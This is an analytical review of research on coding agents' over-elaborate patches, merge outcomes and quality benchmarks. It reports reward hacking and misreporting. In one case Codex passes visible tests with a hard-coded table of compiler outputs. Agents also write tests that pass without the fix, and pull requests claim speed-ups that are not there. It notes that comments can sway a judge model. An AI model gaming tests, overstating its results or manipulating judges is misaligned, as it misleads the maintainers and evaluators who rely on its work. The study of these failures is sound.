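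Differences that large on identical input must come from the models, but their cause is unclear. Companies rarely publish the full reward they use to train their best models, and two models can also differ in training text, human feedback and other ways. A model may also write extra checks because it has learned to assume that every request calls for robust code. When Zhu and colleagues added an instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess across 50 combinations of model and settings fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the pass rate rose by 2.3 points. Much of the over-editing was therefore default behavior that an added instruction could change.

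The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Beam's developers tried to keep the model from cheating to earn the reward for passing tests. They graded each patch in a separate environment and removed later changes from the project's history, where the model might have found the real fix. A judge model then read the patches that passed, and any it classified as a successful hack got no reward. These safeguards target exploits, so a working patch with 40 needless lines would keep its reward unless some other part of the training penalised it.

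Beam's developers also had judge models look for hidden tests that required unsupported assumptions. Removing or correcting such tests could indirectly reduce excess code, because agents would have less reason to add code in case a hidden test requires it.

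## Agent pull requests in live repositories

Pull request decisions in live repositories could show whether maintainers reject over-elaborate code, and later changes could show whether agents' code needs more repair than human code. But nobody assigns agents to projects at random, so the repositories, tasks and people involved also differ, and the effects of those differences can be mistaken for differences in the code itself.

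### The AIDev dataset

Most of the evidence comes from AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. Hao Li and colleagues first described it in 2025. One release contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories, according to Dautovi and Wu. A later one contains 2.7 million, but *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 71,677 of them went to repositories with more than 100 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark.

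AIDev attributes a pull request to an agent based on signs such as the account that opened it or a co-author line. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports an audit of 325 merged pull requests attributed this way. An agent had made substantive changes in 88.9% of them, and 6.2% were a person's work.

Merge rates also depend on who can merge. Copilot, Devin and Jules open pull requests from a bot account, so somebody else has to merge them. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the person running the agent, who usually merges the result. Among the performance fixes that Qi and colleagues studied, projects merged 73% of Codex's and 30% of Devin's. Much of that gap may come from this difference in who can merge, although projects merged only 42% of Cursor's fixes, which also come from the user's account.

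People who merge their own agent's fixes often do so quickly. They merged 209 of 306 within an hour, and 97% of those 209 had no human comment. In one case, Codex changed the audio library wavesurfer.js so that zooming would reuse stored frequency data, and the owner merged the 19-line fix after four minutes. But the new code checks a field that it never sets, so it still recalculates the data when it draws from decoded audio.

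### Reasons for rejection

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues read 717 closed agent pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars. Of the 353 rejected ones, 35.7% had a visible failure by the agent, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% had a workflow reason, such as a duplicate or long inactivity. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason.

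Peralta and colleagues conclude that counting rejections substantially overstates agents' errors. That conclusion depends on how many of the unexplained third of rejections were agent failures. Agent failures account for 36% of all rejections if none of them were, and 69% if all were. Among rejections with a visible reason, the share is 53%.

These categories don't cover over-elaborate code. A working patch that a maintainer closed because it was too long to be worth reading would fit neither definition well. Qi and colleagues included a category for "scope or noise" when they sorted 480 rejected performance fixes, but it was not among the five most common stated reasons and accounts for at most 5% of rejections. Another 6% were rejections of the design, which could include some over-elaborate fixes. But 61% of the rejections gave no reason, so maintainers may object to excess more often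 than they write it down.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises a study by Ehsani and colleagues in which projects merged larger agent changes less often. This evidence is indirect, and task difficulty could explain the result.

### Size and descriptions

*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compares 31,268 closed agent pull requests with 6,135 human ones. Projects merged 76.8% of the agent pull requests and 82.8% of the human ones. The median agent pull request changed 90 lines and the median human one changed 88, a difference that is not statistically significant. Agents changed fewer files, with a median of three compared with four for humans.

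The twofold difference in length on SWE-bench Verified comes from comparing agents and developers on the same tasks, but in live repositories their work differed. Agents added features in 43% of their pull requests, compared with 28% for humans, and also did more documentation and testing. Because of these differences, the similar lengths of their pull requests don't show that agents write as concisely as people.

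The comparison also depends on which human pull requests are used. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) started from the same 33,596 agent pull requests but included human ones only from repositories where agents also worked, with a cap on the number from each. The human median was then 52 lines, compared with medians between 61 and 96 for four of the agents and 495 for Claude Code, though Claude Code contributed only 459 pull requests.

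Agents describe their changes about as well as people do. A pull request consists of one or more commits, each a saved step with its own message. Pham and Ghaleb scored how closely the meaning of each description matched the changes it described, with 1 as the maximum. Agents' commit messages matched the code better than humans' did (0.72 against 0.68), but their pull request descriptions matched the commits slightly less well (0.86 against 0.88). *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions closely match their code. A description can cover the right subject and still overstate success, so these scores don't contradict the evidence of unfaithful reports.

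The length of a pull request's description does not appear to affect its chances of being merged. When Qi and colleagues compared merged and rejected performance fixes by the same agent, they found no difference in description length. Across all agents, rejected fixes had a median of 271 words and merged ones 97, but this gap reflects differences between agents. Codex writes about 40 words and has a high merge rate, while Copilot and Devin write 250 to 400 and have lower merge rates.

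### Fixes that replace code and fixes that add it

Qi and colleagues studied 1,262 pull requests in which an agent tried to make software faster or less wasteful. Repositories had merged 57% of the 1,105 that were closed. The best predictor of merging was the repository's record with earlier agent pull requests. Repositories that had merged at most 40% of those earlier pull requests merged 33% of the ones in the study, while repositories that had merged over 90% merged 84%.

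Merged fixes were smaller, with a median of 90 changed lines against 159 for rejected ones. Within individual agents, however, this difference held for Copilot but not for Codex or Devin. A steadier difference was in how much code the fix removed:

deleted-line share = deleted lines ÷ (added lines + deleted lines).

Deleted lines as a share of all changed lines are near 0.5 for a fix that rewrites code in place and near 0 for one that only adds code. The share was 0.26 for merged fixes and 0.15 for rejected ones. The difference held for each of the three agents with the most fixes, and merged fixes had the higher share in 50 of the 74 repositories that had both merged and rejected fixes. The difference was clear in projects that decide case by case, but not in those that rarely merge agents' work.

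In GitButler, a tool for managing code branches, each entry in a list looked up the user's name and email separately. Copilot's fix was a service that cached them for 30 seconds. It had 14 methods, six of which existed only to satisfy an interface that the same change introduced. Excluding tests, the fix added 175 lines and deleted 13. A maintainer closed the pull request within 90 minutes, writing that "the query system has caching built in". Copilot had included a test that the second lookup came from the cache, but such a test can pass even when the project doesn't need a new cache.

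To test whether a reader could tell which fixes were merged, the researchers gave a language model 40 pairs, each with one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same repository. The model chose the merged fix in 33 pairs. It judged that the rejected fix added more machinery in 25 pairs and the merged fix did in 9. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model may have seen the outcomes in its training data and some merged fixes may have been tidied during review. The researchers' own labels for added machinery, such as a new file or a new shared component, did not predict acceptance once they controlled for the agent and the shape of the change.

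Maintainers may therefore prefer changes that replace code, which would discourage over-elaboration in a way that a test-based score doesn't. But a problem that needs a new mechanism may also be riskier to fix, and maintainers could be reacting to that risk.

### Tests that pass without the fix

Including a test made no detectable difference to acceptance. Projects merged 55% of the performance fixes that changed tests and 58% of those that didn't. The kind of test made no detectable difference either.

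Many of the tests could not have shown that the fix worked. Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged fixes that changed tests, choosing ones that were practical to build and measure. For 28 of them, the tests could run on the old code, and in 17 of those cases they all passed. This is partly to be expected, since a speed-up shouldn't change a program's behaviour. An ordinary functional test can help check that the behaviour hasn't changed, but it isn't evidence of a speed-up.

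Even a speed test can be too loose to help. In one pull request, Copilot added a test requiring a function to finish within 100 milliseconds. The old code took about 41 microseconds, so the test would fail only if the function became more than 2,000 times slower.

### Code after the merge

Three studies followed agents' code after projects had accepted it. Two report hazard ratios, which compare how quickly agents' and humans' lines are changed or deleted. A ratio above 1 means agents' lines are changed or deleted sooner.

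| Study | Code followed | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* | Lines added in 182 repositories over 13 months | Similar rate of change overall (1.11, not significant), but more bug fixes and other corrections (1.49) |
| Kraishan | 26,283 merged pull requests, for 90 days each | Fewer reverts than humans for Codex, more for Devin, and no extra follow-up work per line for any agent |
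| Rahman and colleagues | 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests, for at least five months | Code from supervised agents, mostly Copilot, often lasts longer than human code, with no reliable difference for Devin |

The clearest disagreement is about corrections. Xia and Miller found that bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agents' lines after 180 days, compared with 2.7% of humans'. Rahman and colleagues applied a similar design to their own data and got a hazard ratio for corrections of 0.68 when they sorted commits mainly by keywords, and 1.37 when language models sorted them. Keyword rules make mistakes such as counting a code style fix as a bug fix. Neither ratio was statistically significant, and the 1.37 is compatible with Xia and Miller's hazard ratio of 1.49. Xia and Miller's classifier also agreed with human labels much better than Rahman and colleagues' keyword rules did.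 The re-run therefore shows that the result is fragile but doesn't show that it is wrong.

Kraishan measured follow-up work by counting later commits to the file that each pull request changed most, then dividing by the number of lines the pull request changed. Claude Code had a median of 0.5 commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for humans. But its median pull request was 495 lines long, while the human median was 52. Multiplying the medians gives roughly 2.5 follow-up commits for Claude Code and 2.8 for humans, so nearly all of its advantage comes from dividing by length. An agent could improve its score by adding lines that nobody edits later.

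Kraishan found reverts for 6.1% of Codex's merged pull requests, 14.5% of Devin's and 11.5% of humans', but some of those reverts may have undone someone else's change. Kraishan's program looked for later commits to the same file whose message suggested a revert, so this error is more likely in busy files.

Whether Devin's code appears to change sooner than human code depends on the statistical method. A single commit can change thousands of lines in one repository, so those lines are not independent observations. Rahman and colleagues found that Devin's code changed sooner in 15 of 22 analyses across repositories when they treated lines as independent, but in only 3 when they allowed for lines in the same repository changing together. A single pull request also supplied 41.7% of Devin's lines, and the hazard ratio rose from 0.90 when every line counted equally to 1.19 when every pull request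 did.

The studies also differ on who maintains agents' code. Xia and Miller found that agents made nearly half of the later changes to lines that agents had written. Rahman and colleagues found that humans made 87.7% of the commits that changed agents' code. Counting lines instead of commits doesn't explain the difference, since agents still made under 10% of the changes in Rahman and colleagues' dataset. The likelier explanation is the choice of projects, because Xia and Miller selected repositories where agents had been active for at least three months.

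Pham and Ghaleb looked for functions and classes that projects later removed, which is a closer measure of unneeded code. Projects removed 7.33% of the functions and classes that agents had added, compared with 4.10% of those added by humans. Half of the removals of agent code came within three days, compared with 34 days for human code. The researchers attribute the early removals to agents' greater share of documentation and test work, though some of the removed code may have been unnecessary.

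How long code survives doesn't reliably show whether a project needed it. Developers may leave a check for an impossible input in place for years because they have no reason to touch it, while they may change a necessary line in an active feature every month.

### Review load

Agents can burden reviewers by sending too many pull requests or by making each one longer than it needs to be, and complaints often mix the two. Xia and Miller describe developers who say that generating code takes little effort, but that they have to review it and clean it up. Xia and Miller argue that agents now produce code faster than people can review it, but acknowledge that they don't measure this directly.

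In the analysis, agents' code needed relatively more maintenance in projects that merged more pull requests without review. Relative maintenance was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges. This result is only just statistically significant, and the six project characteristics analyzed together explain 6% of the variation between projects.

A large number of pull requests can be a problem even when each change is small. Qi and colleagues cite studies from 2021 and 2023 in which maintainers saw older bots' activity as noise. One of those bots is Dependabot, which proposes updates to the libraries a project uses. Such an update may change only a line or two.

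*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that 54.9% of agent pull requests and 58.5% of human ones needed no revision, with no significant difference in how much the rest changed. This also suggests that the extra load on reviewers comes more from the number of agent pull requests than from their length. However, revisions don't capture reading time, and the study found that reviewers put non-trivial effort into making sure that documentation and comments matched agents' code.

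Two results fit the complaint about length or complexity better. In Kraishan's data, Claude Code's pull requests waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review, compared with one to four hours for other agents', plausibly because Claude Code's were so much longer. The review records cover only 5% to 51% of pull requests, depending on the agent, and none written by humans. Xia and Miller cite a study by He and colleagues of 807 repositories that adopted Cursor. Development sped up for a while, but the added complexity persisted and eventually slowed the projects down. More complex code takes longer to review, but the complexity may be needed.

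Limiting the number of agent pull requests wouldn't make each patch any shorter. If a project instead required patches to be minimal, each one would be quicker to read, but the project could still receive a hundred of them in a week.

### Merging as a measure of a good change

Unlike a benchmark score, a merge reflects a decision by someone with a stake in the project. But the same change can succeed or fail depending on who submits it. In crewAI, a framework for building agents, Devin proposed deleting two lines that it described as duplicating text in a prompt. The only response was an AI-written review posted from a maintainer's account, and Devin closed the pull request after eight days without activity. A human developer later proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change in seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later.

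Qi and colleagues compared 1,059 agent pull requests, almost all by Devin, with 953 human ones in five repositories.

| | Agent | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by someone other than the author | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, of those approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, of those not approved | 12% | 61% |
| Merged overall | 41% | 80% |
| Merged by someone other than the author | 39% | 35% |

Human work looks twice as acceptable as Devin's by overall merge rate. Much of that gap comes from people merging their own changes without anyone's approval, which Devin's bot account rarely does. Devin's lower approval rate is better evidence that reviewers had doubts, but the crewAI case shows that an agent can fail to get approval for a change that reviewers readily accept from a person.

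A merge is also weak evidence that a change does what its description claims. Of the 30 merged performance fixes that the researchers reran, 18 delivered the claimed improvement, 3 delivered less than claimed, and 9 made no significant difference or slowed the program down. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions didn't mention. The sample was weighted towards small fixes that were easy to run, so these proportions may not hold for other fixes.

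Reviewers often leave no trace of having examined a change. In the sample from Peralta and colleagues, 79.1% of merged agent pull requests had neither feedback that led to a revision nor a correction by a reviewer. Some of those changes may have been good enough to accept immediately, but others may not have been read carefully. METR's maintainers reviewed every patch, though their decisions did not affect their projects.

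Merge decisions are more informative when researchers compare changes by the same agent in the same repository, as with the deleted-line share. Even then, the merged and rejected changes do different things. To remove this difference, Qi and colleagues propose that researchers, with the maintainers' consent, submit the same optimisation to the same repositories in two forms, one that replaces existing code and one that adds new code around it.

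## Benchmarks that score more than passing the tests

Merge decisions reflect a project's own standards, but they also depend on who submits a change and who reviews it. A benchmark can give every agent the same task, and several research groups have added measures of code quality to benchmarks. Some measure the code itself or test whether later changes to it succeed, while others use a language model to judge the patch. Each method detects something that SWE-bench's tests miss, but over-elaborate code can still score well on all of them.

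### Agents that extend their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to build on their own earlier work, unlike SWE-bench, which grades each patch once. Its first version has 20 problems with 93 stages in total. At each stage, the agent receives a new specification and the files it left at the previous stage, but it doesn't see the earlier conversation or the tests. The specification covers only the program's outward behaviour, so the agent chooses the internal structure.

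One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. The first stage requires only simple text searches in Python files. Later stages add other programming languages, searches based on the structure of the code, and automatic corrections. An agent can pass the first stage by writing Python-specific logic throughout the program, but must then restructure it when the next stage adds JavaScript and C++.

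A stage counts as solved if the program passes all the tests for that stage and for earlier stages. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 17.2% of stages, the most of the 11 models. No model solved every stage of any problem.

The researchers also measured the code after each stage. Their first measure is

verbosity = (lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code) ÷ all lines of code.

They wrote 137 rules to detect wasteful patterns, such as storing a value in a variable that the program uses only once. A line that is both wasteful and duplicated counts once.

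The other measure, structural erosion, shows how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. It gives each function a mass, which combines its length with its cyclomatic complexity:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

structural erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions.

In a circuit simulation problem, Opus 4.6 kept adding commands to one function. Over eight stages, the function grew from 84 lines to 1,099, and its complexity rose from 29 to 285. Nine of its branches repeated the same code for reading options.

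Verbosity rose in 89.8% of the runs and erosion in 80%. The researchers also compared the agents' programs with 48 human-maintained Python repositories.

| Average | Agents' programs | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Share of lines matching a wasteful pattern | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Share of duplicated lines | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Structural erosion | 0.68 | 0.31 |

By this measure, agents' code is 2.2 times as verbose as human code. In a revised version of the study, with 36 problems and 473 repositories, the ratio is 2.3, but verbosity rises in a smaller share of runs, 75.5%.

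Nearly all the difference in verbosity comes from the wasteful patterns, which the researchers chose because agents often produce them. Rules written to catch human habits might have narrowed the gap. The repositories also differ from the benchmark's programs in purpose and age, and Orlanski and colleagues present them as a reference point rather than a matched comparison.

Of the 20 human repositories tracked in the paper, 67% ended more verbose than they started. The median increase was 25%, compared with 43% for agents. The abstract therefore overstates the contrast with agents when it describes human code as staying flat over time.

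The results don't show that the models that solve more stages write worse code. Opus 4.6 had both the highest solve rate and the most eroded code, but GPT-5.4 had the second-highest solve rate and the least eroded and least verbose code. Across the 11 models, solve rate has a correlation of about 0.34 with erosion and 0.18 with verbosity. With so few models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

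It is also unclear whether eroded code makes later stages harder to pass. Erosion had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next stage (−0.018) and a weak one with the cost of that stage (0.167). The number of lines correlated more strongly with both (−0.212 and 0.502), but programs are also longest at the late stages, which may be harder for other reasons.

An agent could improve both measures without improving the code. Suppose a program has a 100-line function with a complexity of 19 and a 16-line function with a complexity of 5. Their masses are 190 and 20, so erosion is 190/210, or 0.90. If the agent cut the long function at an arbitrary point into two functions with a complexity of 10 each, erosion would fall to zero, because no function would exceed the threshold.

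Verbosity can even fall when an agent adds unneeded code. If 300 of a program's 1,000 lines are flagged as wasteful or duplicated, its verbosity is 0.3. Adding 500 unflagged lines for a feature that nobody requested lowers it to 0.2. The measure therefore detects wordy code, but not code that the task didn't need.

### Prompts for cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues also tried a prompt that discouraged unusual defensive checks, trivial helper functions, needless comments and very large functions. At the first stage, it cut verbosity by 34.5% for GPT-5.4 and 33.2% for GPT-5.3 Codex. But verbosity and erosion then rose about as fast as they did with the ordinary prompt. A prompt to plan before coding had a similar effect.

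The cleaner code passed about as many tests, with no statistically significant change in any pass rate for either model. This suggests that much of the verbosity had not raised the score. However, the comparison covers only 20 problems, so it could have missed a small effect.

In the revised version, agents given the prompt for cleaner code passed all the tests of basic functionality in a smaller share of stages. The share fell by 1.6 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 3.5 for GPT-5.5 and 3.6 for GPT-5.3 Codex. Each run covered 196 stages, so differences of this size could be due to chance. If they are real, some of the code the prompt discouraged was helping agents pass.

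Cleaner code can also cost more to produce. In the first version, the prompt raised the cost of running GPT-5.4 on the whole benchmark from $304 to $450, but it did not raise the cost for GPT-5.3 Codex. A team that looked only at pass rates would have no reason to pay the extra.

### The next change as a test of maintainability

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests the maintainability of code more directly, by asking an agent to change it. It uses 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

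For each task, they deleted the bodies of the relevant functions but kept their names and parameters, then asked an agent to restore the missing behaviour. They accepted the agent's version only if it passed the pass-to-pass tests and still failed every fail-to-pass test. An accepted version therefore worked like the original code, including its bug or missing feature. The agent then had to resolve the benchmark's issue twice, starting once from the agent-written functions and once from the human-written ones.

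The table shows how many percentage points the resolve rate changed when the agent started from agent-written code.

| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

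The rate fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The figures cover only tasks for which all four models produced a usable first version, and the last benchmark had only 16 such tasks. The published percentages imply that SWE-bench Multilingual had 32, so each difference in that row comes from a single task. The researchers also ran each condition only once. The results for Verified and Pro are more informative, and the rate fell in seven of those eight comparisons.

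In 454 cases across all the models and tasks, the agent succeeded from one starting point and failed from the other. It succeeded from the human code in 64.3% of them. To find out why, Patel and colleagues compared the two versions on length, complexity and other properties. The length and complexity of the agent-written functions didn't predict which version would do better.

When the agent's functions checked input or handled errors differently from the human ones, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high. An agent might add a check that raises an error, or return a default value where the human code would stop. Unrequested checks can therefore cause problems later, although this category also includes errors that the agent's code should have raised but didn't. A language model that examined the individual failures traced only about a fifth of them to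 such a change.

Part of the gap may come from the experiment's design. The human functions come from the public repository, so the models may have seen them in training, along with the eventual fix. The project's developers also wrote the final tests to go with that code. The agent only filled in functions whose names and parameters already existed, so the experiment provides little evidence about the large design choices that matter in SlopCodeBench.

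Agents trained on the success of later changes could learn to write more general code than the current task needs, in case the next task uses it. Patel and colleagues excluded the clearest cases of this by discarding first versions that already passed any of the follow-on tests. A benchmark without that filter would reward correct guesses about future work, while wrong guesses would leave extra code to maintain.

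### Hidden tests that combine features

The SpecBench experiments by Zhao and colleagues measure how far an agent's score on visible tests overstates what works:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

The 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Visible tests check one feature at a time, and hidden tests combine several, as users will according to the specification. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the agent had written separate code for each type of query. When a query joined two tables and then grouped the results, the grouping code couldn't find the columns the join had added.

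Gaps were larger on bigger tasks. The 90th-percentile gap, where the worst tenth of results begins, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. Size explains only part of the variation (R² = 0.21).

The most extreme failure was a "compiler" that didn't compile anything. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program kept the table because it had the higher visible score, and a rule favoring shorter code would also have kept it.

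Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, but they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the failures they examined came from features that didn't work together or from missed edge cases. Weaker models also had larger gaps, which suggests that many gaps reflect a lack of skill.

Showing agents additional tests that combined features didn't reliably narrow the gap. It fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

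The gap is also misleading by itself, since a program that fails every test has a gap of zero. Readers also need the pass rate on the hidden tests. Even that rate, like SWE-bench's, does not reward leaving out features that nobody requested.

### Checklists written for each task

A language model can judge properties that tests don't cover, including whether a patch stays within the scope of the task. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, had an agent study each repository before the fix and write a checklist for the task. Each criterion has a weight from 1 for a minor point to 3 for an essential one. A second model then reads the issue and the patch, without running anything, and marks each criterion as met or not met:

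score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria.

The criteria cover which files and functions the patch edits, whether it does what the issue asks, and how the program will behave. They also cover what the researchers call integrity, meaning whether the patch causes collateral damage such as weakened tests, unnecessary dependency changes or unrelated edits.

An invented checklist for the earlier `parse_date()` example might give 3 points for returning `None` on empty text, 3 for still reading valid dates, 2 for keeping the edit inside the date parser and 2 for making no unrelated changes. The agent's patch, with its needless logging line and renamed variable, would lose the last 2 points and score 8/10. A minimal patch that could no longer read valid dates would score 7/10.

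This score penalises excess, but the penalty doesn't grow with the amount. A patch with 200 unrelated lines would also get 8/10, so an agent that had already lost those two points would have no further incentive to limit unrelated changes.

The researchers tested the method on 7,291 patches from 15 systems on SWE-bench Verified. A passing patch scored higher than a failing one for the same task about 83% of the time, counting ties as half. On the integrity criteria alone, the figure was 58%; chance would be 50%. Gerek and colleagues point out that a patch can avoid collateral damage without fixing the bug.

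The figure for integrity is slightly above 50%. It would be below 50% if passing patches usually caused more collateral damage than failing ones, so this result shows no sign that unrelated changes go with passing or that the resolve rate rewards excess. But the integrity criteria also cover other faults, and an agent that can't find the bug may leave more unneeded changes behind.

The method may also be less sensitive to excess because of how the researchers developed it. They used an automatic search to improve the instructions for writing checklists, with SWE-bench's pass-or-fail results as feedback. Such a search favours criteria that predict whether the tests will pass, and the integrity criteria hardly predict this.

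The scores are only moderately reliable. When the same patch was judged five times against the same checklist, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.02, but generating a new checklist changed a patch's score by about 0.11 on average. The developers' own patches averaged 0.81, and 9.4% of them scored below 0.5. Those low scores may come from real faults in the patches, checklist items that the task didn't require, or mistakes by the judge.

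An agent could also try to influence the judge through comments in its patch, which the judge reads along with the code. In the experiments on programming-contest solutions, adding a comment that called the code correct raised approval.

### A minimum standard for quality

*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a judge model to set a minimum standard. Its benchmark, CropChat, has 242 tasks from 61 public repositories and was built from recorded conversations between developers and coding agents. It evaluates each patch with hidden tests and a quality review.

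The judge gives each patch 0, 1 or 2 points each for clarity, design and fit with the repository. A 0 means a fault serious enough to block merging, a 1 means acceptable, and a 2 means clearly good. The judge scores every patch three times, and a patch passes if its median total is at least 3 out of 6 and no category receives a 0 more than once. The researchers discarded any task where the developers' own change failed this review.

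None of the three categories covers whether the task required the code. Suppose a task asks for a CSV export and the agent also writes an Excel export, which the maintainer would have to review and maintain. The Excel export could still earn full marks in every category if it has clear names, a sensible structure and the same style as the rest of the project.

A judge could prefer the longer patch if the extra layers looked like good design. The pass mark limits this effect, because a patch that is acceptable in all three categories passes and gains nothing from further improvement. A benchmark that averaged the points would give agents more reason to write elaborate patches.

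Lu and colleagues also mention FrontierCode and SWE Atlas, two benchmarks that combine tests with rubrics for qualities such as maintainability and adherence to a project's standards. *SWE-Gate* bases its tests on maintainers' review comments, so it doesn't rely on a judge model, but an objection such as "this helper isn't worth having" is hard to express as a test.

### Whether tests should remain the main measure

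Gorinova and colleagues argue that current benchmarks don't match how people now use agents. One objection is that hidden tests check only local behaviour. An agent can pass them all while duplicating existing code or ignoring the project's design, and a reviewer would reject the result immediately. Another is that a single score doesn't show which part of a system needs improvement.

They propose checking properties that any good solution should have, such as reusing existing code and following the project's conventions. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to specify such properties in general without also dictating how to write the code, and call this the central open problem in evaluating coding agents. They also suggest using slow but realistic evidence, such as reverted changes and production failures, to decide which quick checks to trust.

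People usually defend tests as cheap to run, repeatable and hard to dispute. Repeatability is the strongest argument. Apart from the occasional unreliable test, a patch gets the same result every time, whereas grading it with a new checklist can change its score by a tenth of the scale. That matters when leading agents are only a few points apart.

Tests are also harder to dispute than a judge's opinion, because a failing test identifies a specific input and a wrong result. But a test can be wrong, as OpenAI found when it audited SWE-bench Verified. The cost of testing depends on the repository. Running a test costs little once the project has a working environment, but building that environment can be expensive. Gerek and colleagues report a median cost of $0.25 to write a checklist and half a cent to judge each patch, with no environment needed.

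These advantages justify using tests to check whether code works, and a benchmark can keep its tests while measuring excess separately.

### Separate results or a combined score

SlopCodeBench reports verbosity and erosion separately from the solve rate. CropChat's quality review combines three ratings into a pass or fail, and the checklists combine everything into one weighted average. A combined score makes ranking easier and can serve as a training reward, but somebody has to decide how to weigh quality against correctness.

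That decision can determine which model ranks first. In the first version of SlopCodeBench, Opus 4.6 solved 17.2% of stages with an erosion of 0.774, and GPT-5.4 solved 11.8% with an erosion of 0.515. Suppose a leaderboard used the weighted average of the solve rate and a quality score of 1 minus erosion. Opus leads by 5.4 points on solve rate and trails by 25.9 points on quality. It would therefore rank above GPT-5.4 only if quality had a weight below about 17%, and the data provide no basis for choosing the weight.

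Reporting each measure separately lets readers apply their own priorities. For the two invented agents, a leaderboard could list patch length beside the pass rate. A team with little time for review could then choose agent A for its shorter patches, and a team that needed every possible fix could choose agent B. But many readers would still sort by pass rate, and a company could still train its agent only to raise it.

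One compromise is a minimum standard that requires a patch to pass the tests and stay within a limit on unneeded code. An agent then can't make up for broken code by keeping it short, as it could if the benchmark rewarded quality alone. But someone still has to choose the limit, and an agent that meets it has no reason to improve further.

The most useful results to add to benchmarks like SWE-bench would be the amount of unneeded code, the length of the patch without its tests, and the cost of the run. Tests should have their own column because many are worth keeping. To limit the effect of task difficulty, comparisons of unneeded code should use only tasks that every listed agent solved. Each entry should also name the harness version, as Gorinova and colleagues recommend, because patch length depends on it too.
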